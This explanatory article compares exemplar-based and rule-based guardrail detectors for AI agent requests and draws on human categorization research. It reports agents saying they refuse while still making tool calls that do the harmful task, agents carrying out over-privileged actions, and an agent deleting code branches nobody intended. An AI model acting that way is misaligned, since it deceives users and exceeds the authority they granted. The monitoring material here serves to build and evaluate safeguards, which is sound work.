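# Exemplar Matching and Rule Reasoning in Recognizing Harmful Agent Requests

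## The decision a detector has to make

Exemplar matching and rule reasoning are two ways of deciding whether a request to an AI agent is harmful. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, a file store, a browser or a payment system, so it can act as well as answer. Companies that run agents often add a separate detector, or "guardrail", that labels a request or planned action harmful or harmless before the agent carries it out.

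A detector that uses exemplar matching stores earlier requests with their labels, called exemplars, and gives a new request the label of the exemplars it most resembles. A detector that uses rule reasoning checks whether the request meets the conditions of a written policy, for instance that customer data may leave the company only with a manager's permission. Psychologists have debated the same contrast in human categorization for half a century. Exemplar matching requires the people who build a detector to supply labelled cases, whereas rule reasoning requires them to state what makes a case harmful.

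### Where a detector sits

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a set of tools it can call, with no planning module or memory. On each turn the model produces either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured instruction that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a file and an address. Microsoft's Foundry documentation lists four points at which a check can run: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, what the tool returns, and the final output. A chatbot without tools has only the input and the output to check.

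A detector's position determines what information it has. An input check can stop a request before the agent touches any file, but it has only the user's words to go on. A tool-call check has the actual recipient and file, but several earlier steps may have run by then. Input checks also leave a gap when agents pass work to one another. In the toolkit that OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* documents, they run only for the first agent in the chain, and OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

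Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run a detector before its riskier tool calls. The detector replaces a person's approval of each command, which is a weak check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and adds a trial with 1,053 paid testers, each shown one plainly dangerous command partway through a session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the detector blocked 89%. The testers were working in a study environment rather than on their own code, which may have made them less careful.

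### Why an agent's requests are harder to judge

When a chatbot does harm, the harm is in the text. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so a classifier can in principle learn to recognize it from examples of text. Actions, by contrast, have to be judged against the authority the user granted, which Li and Zhao call A. They count an action a as over-privileged when the authority it exercises, auth(a), is not contained in A. Their example is the command delete_user(7731). The string is not dangerous to read, and whether the command does harm depends on what the user authorized and on whether the instruction came from the user or from a web page the agent had opened.

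Li and Zhao conclude that no function of the output can decide whether an action is harmful. That seems right if the detector sees only the command, because the command leaves out information needed to decide, but a detector can obtain some of that information. For authorised security testing, OpenAI recommends checking the target, the action, its arguments, the caller's identity and the agreed time window against a written scope. Li and Zhao's argument is also no reason to prefer rules to exemplars, or the reverse, since both kinds of detector fail without information about who granted which permissions.

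It is hard to judge what a user has permitted, even with access to the user's messages. Anthropic tested its detector on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the detector missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not mentioned a forced overwrite of the code's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%, but the kind of mistake fits Li and Zhao's diagnosis well.

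Results from chat are a poor guide to how agents handle harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets that present the same request once as plain chat and twice with tools available. The five models they tested refused 44–76% of the harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary prompting, each model made unsafe tool calls on 10–52% of the requests it had refused in chat. The prompts with tools also named specific tools to use, so wording may account for part of the gap. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in words while making a tool call that carried it out. A detector that checked only the agent's written replies would miss these cases.

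### One request and five variants

Suppose an office agent has access to a company's files and email, and its detector has one harmful request on file: "Copy the customer list to my personal email before I leave on Friday." The request came from an employee with no right to the data. The agent then receives five variants of it.

| Variant | What the user asks | Correct label | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
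| Reworded | "Send the client contacts to my home account before my last day." | Harmful | The same aim in different words |
| Look-alike | "Copy the customer list to the shared archive before I leave on Friday." | Harmless | A different aim in nearly the same words |
| Authorised | The stored request word for word, from someone whose contract lets them keep the list | Harmless | Harm that depends on circumstances |
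| Three-step | Export the list, compress it, mail the file to an outside address, each asked separately | Harmful taken together | Harm made of harmless parts |
| New | Write fifty invented customer reviews of a rival | Harmful | A kind of harm not seen before |

The reworded request and the look-alike need to be considered together, because a detector can easily get one right while getting the other wrong. Flagging everything about customer data catches the reworded theft but also blocks the harmless archiving, while flagging only exact copies allows both. Look-alikes are common in practice. Anthropic points out that the same push of code can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes, and its detector now checks whether the destination is public or private. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a detector trained on such pairs. Each harmful subcategory of its policy has a harmless counterpart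 that keeps the topic and vocabulary and changes only the intent or framing.

The authorised variant of the request has identical wording, so a detector that works from the words alone must give both the same label and get one of them wrong, whether it compares requests with examples or reasons from rules. Extra signals help only if they help show whether the action is permitted. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) uses 24 base cases to examine guardrail signals that trace what caused an agent's tool call. When set to raise no false alarms on authorised actions, the detector missed 62.5% of the matching unauthorised actions with Gemma and 75% with Llama.

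*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screens, formalizes the idea behind the three-step variant. If I is the instruction and o₁ to oₙ are the things the agent encounters while carrying it out, then harm(I) is false, harm(oᵢ) is false for every i, and harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) is true. The office version fits this definition slightly less well because mailing a file to an outside address may raise suspicion by itself, although that last request doesn't mention customers.

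Which of these variants can a detector classify correctly by their similarity to stored cases, and which require something else? That could be a rule, but it could also be a fact about the requester or a memory of earlier steps. It is easy to credit a rule for a correct decision that depended on this extra information.

### Similarity in numbers

To compare requests, a program needs them in numerical form. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model that has learned to give similar lists to texts that people use in similar ways. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses made-up lists of two to show the arithmetic. The stored request is (0.8, 0.6), the look-alike is (0.6, 0.8), the reworded request is (0.28, 0.96) and the invented reviews are (0.96, −0.28). Because each list, as a vector, has length 1, the cosine, a common measure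 of similarity, is the sum of the products of matching entries. The look-alike scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against the stored request, the reworded request scores 0.80 and the reviews score 0.60.

No threshold on that score flags the reworded request and passes the look-alike. Storing the look-alike as a harmless exemplar and judging each request by its nearest exemplar classifies the look-alike correctly. With these numbers, however, it also classifies the reworded request as harmless, because that request is closer to the harmless exemplar (0.94) than to the harmful one (0.80). Other numbers would give other results, and only testing can show whether real embeddings keep such requests apart. No choice of numbers helps with the authorised variant, because identical text has the same embedding and the cosine is 1.

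A detector can also take its numbers from inside a language model. A hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). A 14-token request in a model with 32 layers gives 14 × 32 = 448 hidden states, each perhaps 4,096 numbers long. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, follow common practice and mainly use the last layer's hidden state for the last token, a state that draws on the whole request. A small classifier trained on hidden states is called a probe.

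### How researchers score detectors

Suppose a detector screens 100 requests, 20 of them harmful. It flags 24, of which 16 are harmful and 8 are harmless. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. (Some papers give the false-negative rate instead, which is 1 minus recall.) The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 0.10. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73, and it is low if either is low.

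Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful calls are. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. Assuming ten in 10,000 calls were harmful, a detector with that rate and a recall of 83% would raise about 8 correct alarms and 40 false ones, a precision of 0.17.

All of these measures require a fixed threshold. Many detectors produce a score, and researchers often summarize their performance over every possible threshold. One such summary, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and the harmless ones score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in 4 of the 6 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

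The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over the levels of recall. When the same five cases are ranked from highest score to lowest, precision is 1 of 1 at the first harmful case and 2 of 4 at the second, an average of 0.75. If ten harmless cases take the place of each harmless case, the AUROC stays the same, but precision at the second harmful case drops to 2 of 22 and the average to 0.55. The area under the precision-recall curve is therefore more informative for rare harms.

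### Topic, effect and intent

A high score does not show whether the detector responds to a request's topic, effect or intent. The topic is what the words are about, here customer data and someone's departure. The effect is what changes, and for whom, if the agent complies; here, a company loses control of its customer list. The intent is what the requester wants to achieve, such as taking clients along to a competitor. The look-alike shares the stored request's topic but has no harmful effect or intent.

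An action's effect can also differ from the intent behind it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches of code, which nobody had intended. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, label intent separately from content, which is roughly the counterpart of effect in a chat. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the model refuses. Content can also be harmful when the user's intent is not, as when a summary of a forum thread includes harassing material the user didn't want.

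Intent is the hardest of these to check, because nobody observes it directly. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) took 1,275 prompts chosen for their difficulty and had people infer the user's aim from the prompt alone, then judge whether the prompt was harmful. On prompts with more than one annotator, agreement on harmfulness reached a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary prompts. But if people reading the text agree only moderately, a detector's match with one set of labels is weak evidence that it has inferred the user's intent correctly.

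Surface features are much easier to pick up, and some detectors respond to a request's phrasing without even picking up its topic. Wang and colleagues' probes exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of data. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the test requests with harmless content in the same phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Accuracy fell to between 8% and 37% because the probes still flagged the phrasing.

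*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) shows how a detector can score well on a test by recognizing topic. Its probes separated harmful requests from neutralized versions with an AUROC of 0.97–0.99, but neutralizing had removed the harmful topic along with the harmful operation. The probes also flagged 91–100% of harmless requests rewritten to keep the topic but serve a protective or educational goal. The agents depended less on topic. Replacing the harmful operation with a neutral one raised the rate at which seven models called a web tool by 19 percentage points, while replacing the topic raised it by 8.

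Retraining the probes with the harmless look-alikes recovered most of the lost performance. They then caught at least 98% of the harmful requests that agents had acted on, at a false-positive rate of 5%. A classifier that used only short character sequences from the request did about as well, so even the score after retraining does not prove that the probes detected intent.

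## Exemplar models of human categorization

According to exemplar models of human categorization, people classify a new object by comparing it with specific objects they remember, rather than with a definition or an average. Psychologists write these models as equations and fit them to the errors people make while learning. The equations separate how alike two objects are on each feature from how much each feature counts toward their overall similarity.

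### From definitions to remembered cases

The oldest account treats a concept as a definition, a list of features that every member must have and that together are enough for membership. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) reviews the evidence against this account. If concepts were definitions, every member would be an equally good example, but people judge some members more typical and confirm their membership faster. People also rely on features that membership doesn't require, such as flying when they classify birds, even though penguins don't fly.

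Prototype theory was the main replacement. Posner and Keele proposed in 1968 that people form an impression of a category's central tendency, its prototype, and judge new objects by their distance from it. Experiments seemed to support this. People who had learned to sort a set of patterns could classify the prototype, which they had never seen, about as well as the patterns they had trained on. Several days later, their performance had declined more on the trained patterns than on the prototype, as if they remembered a summary better than the individual patterns.

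Medin and Schaffer showed that memories of individual cases could produce both results. A prototype usually resembles many members of its own category and few of any other, so someone who remembers only cases will still classify it correctly. They treated forgetting as remembered items becoming more alike. This reduces accuracy most for trained patterns, whose advantage was that they exactly matched a stored memory. In a small example, raising the similarity of mismatching features from 0.10 to 0.40 lowered predicted accuracy on a new pattern from 91% to 69%, and lowered it by more on a trained one.

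Medin and Schaffer's context model calculates the similarity between two items by multiplying the contributions of their features, whereas most rival models added them. A matching feature contributes 1, and a mismatching feature contributes a number between 0 and 1. They give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways but is not alive. If that mismatch contributes nearly 0, the overall similarity is nearly 0 however many other features match.

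Multiplication also makes one close match count for more than several loose ones. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. An exemplar with one mismatch and another with three have a combined similarity of 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. Two exemplars with two mismatches each have a combined similarity of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, though the total number of mismatches is the same.

### The generalized context model

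In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to features that vary by degree, such as size. His generalized context model has three equations:

d(x, y) = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y))

P(A) = (sum of s over the exemplars in A) / (sum of s over all exemplars)

The first gives the distance between a new case x and a stored case y. It takes the difference on each feature i, multiplies it by an attention weight wᵢ, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1, so more attention to one feature means less for the others. (This way of adding suits features that people can attend to separately, such as shape and size. For features that people perceive as a whole, modellers usually use straight-line distance.)

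The second equation turns distance into similarity, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The sensitivity c sets how fast it falls. At c = 0 every exemplar counts equally, and at a very high c only the nearest one matters. With yes-or-no features, each mismatch multiplies the similarity by exp(−c·wᵢ), which is Medin and Schaffer's rule. The last equation gives the probability that a person puts x in category A.

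Take the office agent and describe each request by two features: whether it involves sensitive data and whether the destination is outside the company. The stored cases are a harmful one at (1,1), a harmless one at (1,0) and a harmless one at (0,1), and each feature has a weight of 0.5. A new request arrives at (1,1). Its distance from the harmful case is 0, so that similarity is 1. Its distance from each harmless case is 0.5. At c = 2 those similarities are exp(−1) = 0.37 each, and

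P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.37) = 0.58.

At c = 6 they shrink to exp(−3) = 0.05 each, and P(harmful) rises to 0.91. The stored cases and the request are the same both times, so the rise comes entirely from the larger penalty for a mismatch.

With c at 6, the model separates the two variants that were hard to separate by cosine similarity. The reworded theft still sits at (1,1) and scores 0.91, because wording isn't one of the features. The look-alike, which sends the list to a shared archive, sits at (1,0) and scores 0.05. This result depends heavily on the person who chose the features and assigned the ones and zeros, and also on the attention weights. If all the weight went to sensitive data, the model would respond only to topic, so it would treat the theft and the archiving as the same case and score both 0.50.

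### Adding authorisation

The authorised variant, in which an employee's contract lets them keep the list, is also at (1,1). It therefore scores 0.91, the same as the theft, and no choice of weights or sensitivity can give the two cases different scores.

Suppose the detector now records a third feature, authorisation, which is 0 for all three stored cases. The authorised request mismatches every stored case on this feature, so all its similarities shrink by the same factor. That factor cancels when the model divides, so P(harmful) does not change. To change it, the detector also needs a stored authorised case, here a harmless one at (1,1,1), and it has to give the feature some weight. The scores below are P(harmful) at c = 6.

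| Treatment of authorisation | Unauthorised request | Authorised request |
|---|---|---|
| Not a feature | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Weight of one third, no authorised case stored | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Authorised case stored, weight of zero | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Authorised case stored, weight of one third | 0.71 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the unauthorised request scores lower than it did at the start. Attention is now split among three features instead of two, so each mismatch reduces similarity less, and there is one more harmless case nearby. Raising c to 9 restores the original effect of a mismatch and gives scores of 0.87 and 0.05. Adding a feature can therefore weaken a detector on cases it used to get right unless its other settings change too.

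### What remembered cases explain

In their second experiment, Medin and Schaffer tested prototype models against exemplar models. They asked 32 volunteers to sort nine cards, five in category A and four in category B. The cards showed geometric shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. Each of these dimensions had two values, written here as 1 and 0. The volunteers went through the cards up to 16 times, and the experimenter told them after every answer whether they were right.

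The key comparison was between two A cards, 1110 and 1010. A prototype model predicts that 1110 will be easier because it is closer to the prototype of A, 1111. The context model predicts the opposite, because 1110 differs by a single feature from two cards in B, whereas 1010 differs by a single feature from two cards in A and none in B. Volunteers did find 1010 easier, averaging 3.3 errors on it and 4.9 on 1110. On a later test without feedback, the context model predicted accuracy of 79% on 1110 and 94% on 1010, and the volunteers scored 78% and 88%.

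The best-fitting contribution of a mismatch in that test was between 0.14 and 0.18, depending on the feature. A value of 0.16 would give the office theft a score of 0.76, between the two scores above.

The context model did only modestly better than its rivals. For errors during learning, predicted and observed rankings correlated at 0.99 for the context model and 0.81 for a general model that adds up features, a type that includes prototype models. For the later test, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.79. Medin and Schaffer repeated the design with schematic faces, and people again made more errors on the item nearer the prototype (5.5 against 4.2), but the difference was reliable only among the 14 of 32 people who mastered the task.

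Categories that depend on a combination of features are a harder test for prototypes. In *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated a classic 1961 experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, which had only six participants. In the new version, 120 students learned to divide eight figures into two groups of four. The figures varied in shape, interior lines and size, and there were six ways of dividing them, called Types I to VI.

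Type I depends on one feature, and students needed 44 trials on average to master it. Type II depends on two features jointly and took 85 trials. If the features were colour and shape, for example, black squares and white triangles would go in one group, and white squares and black triangles in the other. Types III, IV and V follow one feature with exceptions and took 122 to 134 trials. The only rule for Type VI is a list of its members, and students needed nearly 200 trials to learn it.

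Prototype theory has difficulty explaining how people learn Type II because the two groups have the same average. Each is half black, half white, half squares and half triangles, so comparing items to a prototype can't separate them. An exemplar model can separate them, and it can explain why people learn Type II faster than the types with exceptions. Once a learner stops attending to size, a large black square and a small black square become the same case, leaving four cases to learn instead of eight. People might also have found the short rule that describes Type II, so the result doesn't rule out rule use.

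Within Types III to V, students made the fewest errors on the central members and the most on the exceptions, which have close neighbours in the other group. Exemplar theory expects this pattern, but the three main models that Nosofsky and colleagues tested all predicted it, so it doesn't favour exemplar models over the others.

Exemplar models can also explain typicality without a separate summary of the category. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* bases both typicality and recognition on an item's summed similarity to stored exemplars, without dividing it by the total across categories. On this account, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin because it resembles many more remembered birds. Medin and Schaffer had found a similar pattern for recognition in their fourth experiment, where people correctly called an unseen card new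 38% of the time when it had two near neighbours among the training cards, but only 24% when it had four.

The difference between the sum and the ratio matters when a request is unlike any stored case. The invented customer reviews involve no sensitive data and no outside destination, so they sit at (0,0). At c = 6 the model gives them a P(harmful) of 0.02, which suggests high confidence that they are harmless, even though their summed similarity to the three original cases is only 0.10, compared with 1.10 for the theft. All three cases are far away, and the ratio is low because the harmless ones are slightly closer than the harmful one.

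### How attention weights are learned

In the generalized context model, the researcher fits the attention weights. Kruschke's *ALCOVE*, published in full in 1992, turned the model into a small neural network that learns the weights from feedback. The network has one input node for each feature, one middle node for each exemplar and one output node for each category. An attention strength multiplies each input. Each exemplar node responds according to its similarity to the current case, using the same exponential formula as before. Each category node multiplies the exemplar responses by association weights, which can be positive or negative, and adds up the results.

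After each answer, the network compares its outputs with the correct category and adjusts the association weights and attention strengths in the direction that reduces the squared error. For feature i, differentiating the error gives a change in attention of

Δwᵢ = −λ · c · Σⱼ eⱼ sⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼᵢ|

Here λ is a learning rate and sⱼ is the similarity between the current case and exemplar j. The term eⱼ is positive if a stronger response from exemplar j would have reduced the error and negative if it would have increased the error. The exemplar therefore raises attention to the features on which it differs from the current case when eⱼ is negative, and lowers attention to them when eⱼ is positive.

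In the office example, suppose the network flags the authorised transfer because it resembles the stored theft, and is then given the correct label, "harmless". The two cases differ only in authorisation, so the correction increases attention to authorisation. The stored harmless cases act to reduce that attention, but only weakly, because they are less similar to the transfer. The correction works only if authorisation is already an input, because Kruschke designed the network to learn which of its given features are relevant, not to create new ones.

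Kruschke also ran a simulation with a simple rule and two exceptions, and presented the exceptions four times as often as the other cases. At first the network did better on the exceptions. With no change to its settings, it came to do better on the cases that followed the rule as its attention moved away from the irrelevant feature. Kruschke had no human data for that arrangement at the time and called the result a demonstration. The basic network is limited because it applies the same attention strengths to every case. Permission decides whether a request involving a customer list is harmful but is irrelevant to a request for invented reviews, so a detector would probably need attention strengths that vary with the kind of request.

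### Can free weights fit anything?

One objection is that a model with adjustable weights explains very little. If researchers can weight each feature however they like, they might be able to explain almost any pattern of answers by similarity to stored cases.

Nosofsky and colleagues' study partly addresses this concern. They fitted ALCOVE to 96 error rates from six problems over 16 blocks of trials, using the same values of four free parameters for every problem. The model accounted for 95.5% of the variance. Three rival models averaged roughly 86%, and one of them had five free parameters, so ALCOVE's advantage did not come from having more free parameters. The network also had to learn its attention strengths from the same feedback the students received, rather than having them fitted as free parameters.

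Eye-tracking data provide evidence for the attention shifts without relying on a fitted model. In *Eyetracking and Selective Attention in Category Learning*, Rehder and Hoffman (2003) ran the Shepard experiment while recording where people looked, and confirmed that participants learned how to allocate their attention.

ALCOVE can also fail. Ashby and Ell (2002) examined its predictions for a simple category structure, based on one feature, and a more complex one. At almost all of 140 parameter settings, either its predicted performance on the simple structure was too poor or the predicted difference in performance between the two structures was too small. Ashby and Ell were arguing against the model, but these failures are evidence against the charge that it is unfalsifiable.

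Smith and Minda raised a more damaging criticism in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000). Much of the case for exemplar models rested on the nine-item category structure from Medin and Schaffer's second experiment, which eight articles had used 30 times over 20 years. Its categories are small, hard to learn and poorly separated, which may push people to memorize individual items. *Prototypes in the Mist* (Smith and Minda, 1998) supports this suspicion. It followed learners from their first trials and found that the exemplar model did best throughout for small, poorly separated categories. The prototype model did much better early on when categories were larger and better separated, and its advantage shrank slowly.

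People probably use both kinds of memory, depending on the category and how long they have been learning it. The two theories are also less opposed than the debate suggests. Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms, in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, reanalysed the same 30 data sets with a model that allows several prototypes per category. The model is a prototype model when it uses one prototype per category, and an exemplar model when it uses one for every stored case.

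None of these replies addresses the choice of features, which gives a modeller far more freedom than the weights do. In the laboratory, the experimenter builds the stimuli from three or four known features and can reasonably assume that people perceive those same features. Medin and Schaffer acknowledged that the features of natural concepts are unknown and "undoubtedly complex". A request to an agent is much more like a natural concept than like a coloured triangle. Nearest-neighbour software takes its features from an embedding or a hidden state instead of having them coded by hand, but nobody has checked that these features include authorisation or anything else that determines whether a request is harmful.

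## Rules in human categorization, and what similarity cannot settle

Critics have objected since the 1970s that similarity depends on which features are compared, and many concluded that people instead sort things by rules, goals or knowledge of causes. Experiments support this conclusion only in part, because people do apply rules but keep comparing new cases with remembered ones as they do so.

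### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means very little unless we say in what respect they are similar. When looking at suitcases in an airport, a spectator may notice their shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about where they are going and who owns them, so which two suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

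Goodman also argued that if every set of objects defines a property, any two objects share as many properties as any other two. The stored theft from the office example and its five variants make six requests. A set that contains both the theft and the look-alike may or may not contain each of the other four, so these two requests share 2⁴ = 16 properties. The theft and its rewording also share 16, as do the theft and the invented reviews. Counting shared properties therefore can't show that the theft is more similar to one request than to another.

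This argument fails if only some sets count as properties, and nobody who builds a similarity measure counts them all. The generalized context model, for instance, starts from a short list of weighted features, which makes similarity exact enough to test. Goodman's point about respects still holds, because something other than similarity has to determine which features are on the list.

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, co-author of the context model, proposed in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that people's background theories determine which shared features matter. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than a tonne and neither can hear, but nobody groups them together because no theory makes those facts relevant. Theories also let people classify by explanation. If a guest jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, onlookers may decide that the guest is drunk because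 drunkenness would explain the jump, although hardly anyone would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people. Similarly, a security officer who sees an employee in their last week export, compress and mail out a client list may conclude that the employee is stealing it, without remembering a similar case.

The weakness of this proposal is that "theory" is about as loose a term as "similarity". Exemplar models have equations that predict how often people will put a given item in a given category, but Murphy and Medin offered no such equation.

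### Categories held together by a goal

Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to take from one's home during a fire. That category includes children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket, which have little in common. The dog is much more like other mammals, most of which don't belong. Ordinary categories follow clusters of features that occur together. An animal with feathers probably flies and builds nests, so birds resemble one another and differ from fish. The fire category cuts across such clusters, and only the goal of limiting the loss unites its members.

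The category of harmful requests is similar in this respect. The theft of a customer list shares almost no features with the invented reviews and nearly all of its features with the look-alike. The harmful requests belong together because someone who wants to prevent harm would want to stop them. Barsalou's definition also requires that most people rarely think of the category and so have no settled memory of it. That doesn't fit harm, which people judge all the time, but Barsalou expected that frequent use could give a goal-based category a settled representation too.

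Some kinds of harmful request also form clusters. Phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to obtain a password, tend to combine urgency with a link to a login page. Exemplar matching should do fairly well on them. Harm that depends on permission is more like the category of barriers. Prison bars and a raging river share almost nothing except that each blocks somebody's way, and the river is no barrier to a person with a boat. Whether a transfer of data is theft likewise depends on how the data, its owner and the person asking are related. The category "harmful request" probably includes both kinds, so a detector's average score may hide large differences in how well it detects each kind of harm.

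Similarity still has a role in goal-based categories. In Barsalou's first experiment, people received eight categories, most of them unusual, such as ways to escape being killed by the Mafia. For each, they picked the members from six candidates and ranked all six by how good an example each was. Across Barsalou's experiments, ad hoc categories had better and worse examples, and the differences were as marked as they are for furniture. Barsalou attributes this to people comparing each item with their concept of the category, whatever kind of category it is. A detector could therefore rank requests sensibly by how typical they are of harm and still draw the boundary between harmful and harmless in the wrong place.

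### The pizza and the quarter

If people categorize by similarity, they should put an object in the category whose members it most resembles. Lance Rips reported a case where they did not in *Similarity, typicality, and categorization* (1989). Participants heard about a round object three inches across, halfway between their estimates for a US quarter (one inch) and for the smallest pizza (five inches). Of those who categorized such objects, 63% chose the category that varies in size, here the pizza. Of those who judged similarity instead, 69% chose the fixed-size category, here the quarter. The likely reason is that the law fixes the size of a quarter, so a three-inch quarter can't exist, while pizzas come in many sizes.

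The generalized context model gets this case wrong if it treats both categories alike. Suppose a person remembers five quarters and five pizzas, with the pizzas measuring 5, 8, 10, 12 and 14 inches, and let c be 0.5 per inch. Each quarter is two inches from the object and has a similarity of exp(−1) = 0.37, so the five quarters total 1.84. Only the smallest pizza is equally close, and the five pizzas total 0.50. The probability of "pizza" is therefore 0.50 / (0.50 + 1.84) = 0.21.

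An exemplar theorist can repair the model by letting a difference in size count more heavily against quarters. With c = 3 for quarters only, their total falls to 0.01 and the probability of "pizza" rises to 0.98. The higher value has the same effect here as a rule that quarters come in one size. A person could have learned to weigh size this way from experience, since all the quarters they remember are the same size, or from knowing about the law. We can't tell which from their answer to this one question.

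Edward Smith and Steven Sloman tried to repeat the result in *Similarity- versus Rule-Based Categorization* (1994). Their first experiment found no split between categorization and similarity judgments. In the second they asked people to think aloud, as Rips had, and 67% chose the variable category when categorizing, against 50% when judging similarity. They then added a typical feature of the fixed category to the description, such as a silver colour for the quarter. With that feature, 77% categorized the object as a quarter and 74% judged it more similar to a quarter. The split therefore appeared only when people thought aloud about a description without such a feature, and even then their similarity judgments were evenly divided instead of favouring the quarter.

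Smith and Sloman concluded that people use typical features as well as necessary ones to categorize. But a silver pizza is very odd, so people may have been rejecting the pizza more than they were forgetting the size of a quarter. Thibaut and Dupont (1997), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments*, avoided this problem by using invented shapes. Twenty-two students learned two categories of ten shapes each, until they had sorted the whole set twice without a mistake. The grouping of a shape's four legs, either one and three or two and two, always identified its category. The upper part was more eye-catching, and was either a mushroom or an angular form. Each form was typical of one category but did not appear on every member.

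The students then judged new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the upper part of the other. Eleven students had seen each typical upper part in only one category, and 10 of them categorized the new shapes by their legs but judged similarity by the upper part. The other 11 had also seen one shape in each category with the upper part typical of the other, and only two of them did the same.

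Thibaut and Dupont argue that both judgments come from one process that sometimes works on different features. If they are right, the split is not evidence for a separate rule system, since an exemplar model that put all its attention on the legs would sort the shapes correctly. The result is still a problem for a detector that relies on overall resemblance, because a request's topic is often as noticeable as the mushroom, while permission, like the grouping of the legs, is easy to overlook.

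### Knowing the rule does not stop the matching

Participants in those experiments had to find or recall the rule. In *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule* (1991), Scott Allen and Lee Brooks told people the rule at the start. In the design Brooks and colleagues used, people sort drawings of imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". A builder has at least two of three features, such as six legs, an angular body and spots. People practise on eight animals, five times each, and then classify new ones.

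Each new animal is a copy of a practised one with a single feature changed. A builder with all three features is still a builder without its spots, because it keeps the other two. But a builder with only spots and six legs becomes a digger when it loses its spots, even though it still looks almost exactly like a builder. The rule is equally easy to apply in both cases, but people were slower and far less accurate when the new animal resembled a practised one from the other category. In later versions of the experiment, error rates for the two kinds of animal differed by 20 to 40 percentage points or more. The office look-alike has the same structure, since changing only the destination turns the stored theft into a harmless request.

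The effect depends on how close the resemblance is. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule*, found no effect in their first experiment and a clear one in their second, where the new items were more like the old ones. In a larger experiment, 190 undergraduates had the rule on a sheet of paper beside the screen throughout. The gap in errors was 38 percentage points for the closer copies and 12 for the less close ones. The gap was larger after practice on eight animals than after practice on 20 animals seen twice each. The 68 students who made no mistakes on the misleading animals still took longer to answer correctly for those animals (1,685 milliseconds) than for the other animals (1,422 milliseconds).

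Policies for detectors often include a few worked examples. If language models behave as these students did, a small set of memorable examples could distort verdicts on requests that look like them more than a large and varied set would.

"At least two of three features" is arguably hardly a rule, because applying it amounts to asking whether an animal is similar enough to the ideal builder. Paying attention to similarity is then a sensible way to apply it. Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, addressed this objection by using rules that allow no partial matches. One rule required an upside-down triangle at the sides, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. People saw 12 examples three times each and then judged 96 new items, half of which obeyed the rule. Half of the items resembled the examples, but only in features that weren't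 part of the rule, so anyone who went by similarity alone would be right 50% of the time.

People made errors on only 5–9% of the items, so they were clearly using the rule. Yet they accepted correct items 62 milliseconds faster when those items resembled the examples. When the experimenters told people after each answer whether they were right, errors fell but the difference in speed grew to 114 milliseconds. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the effect of similarity is mandatory and outside conscious control.

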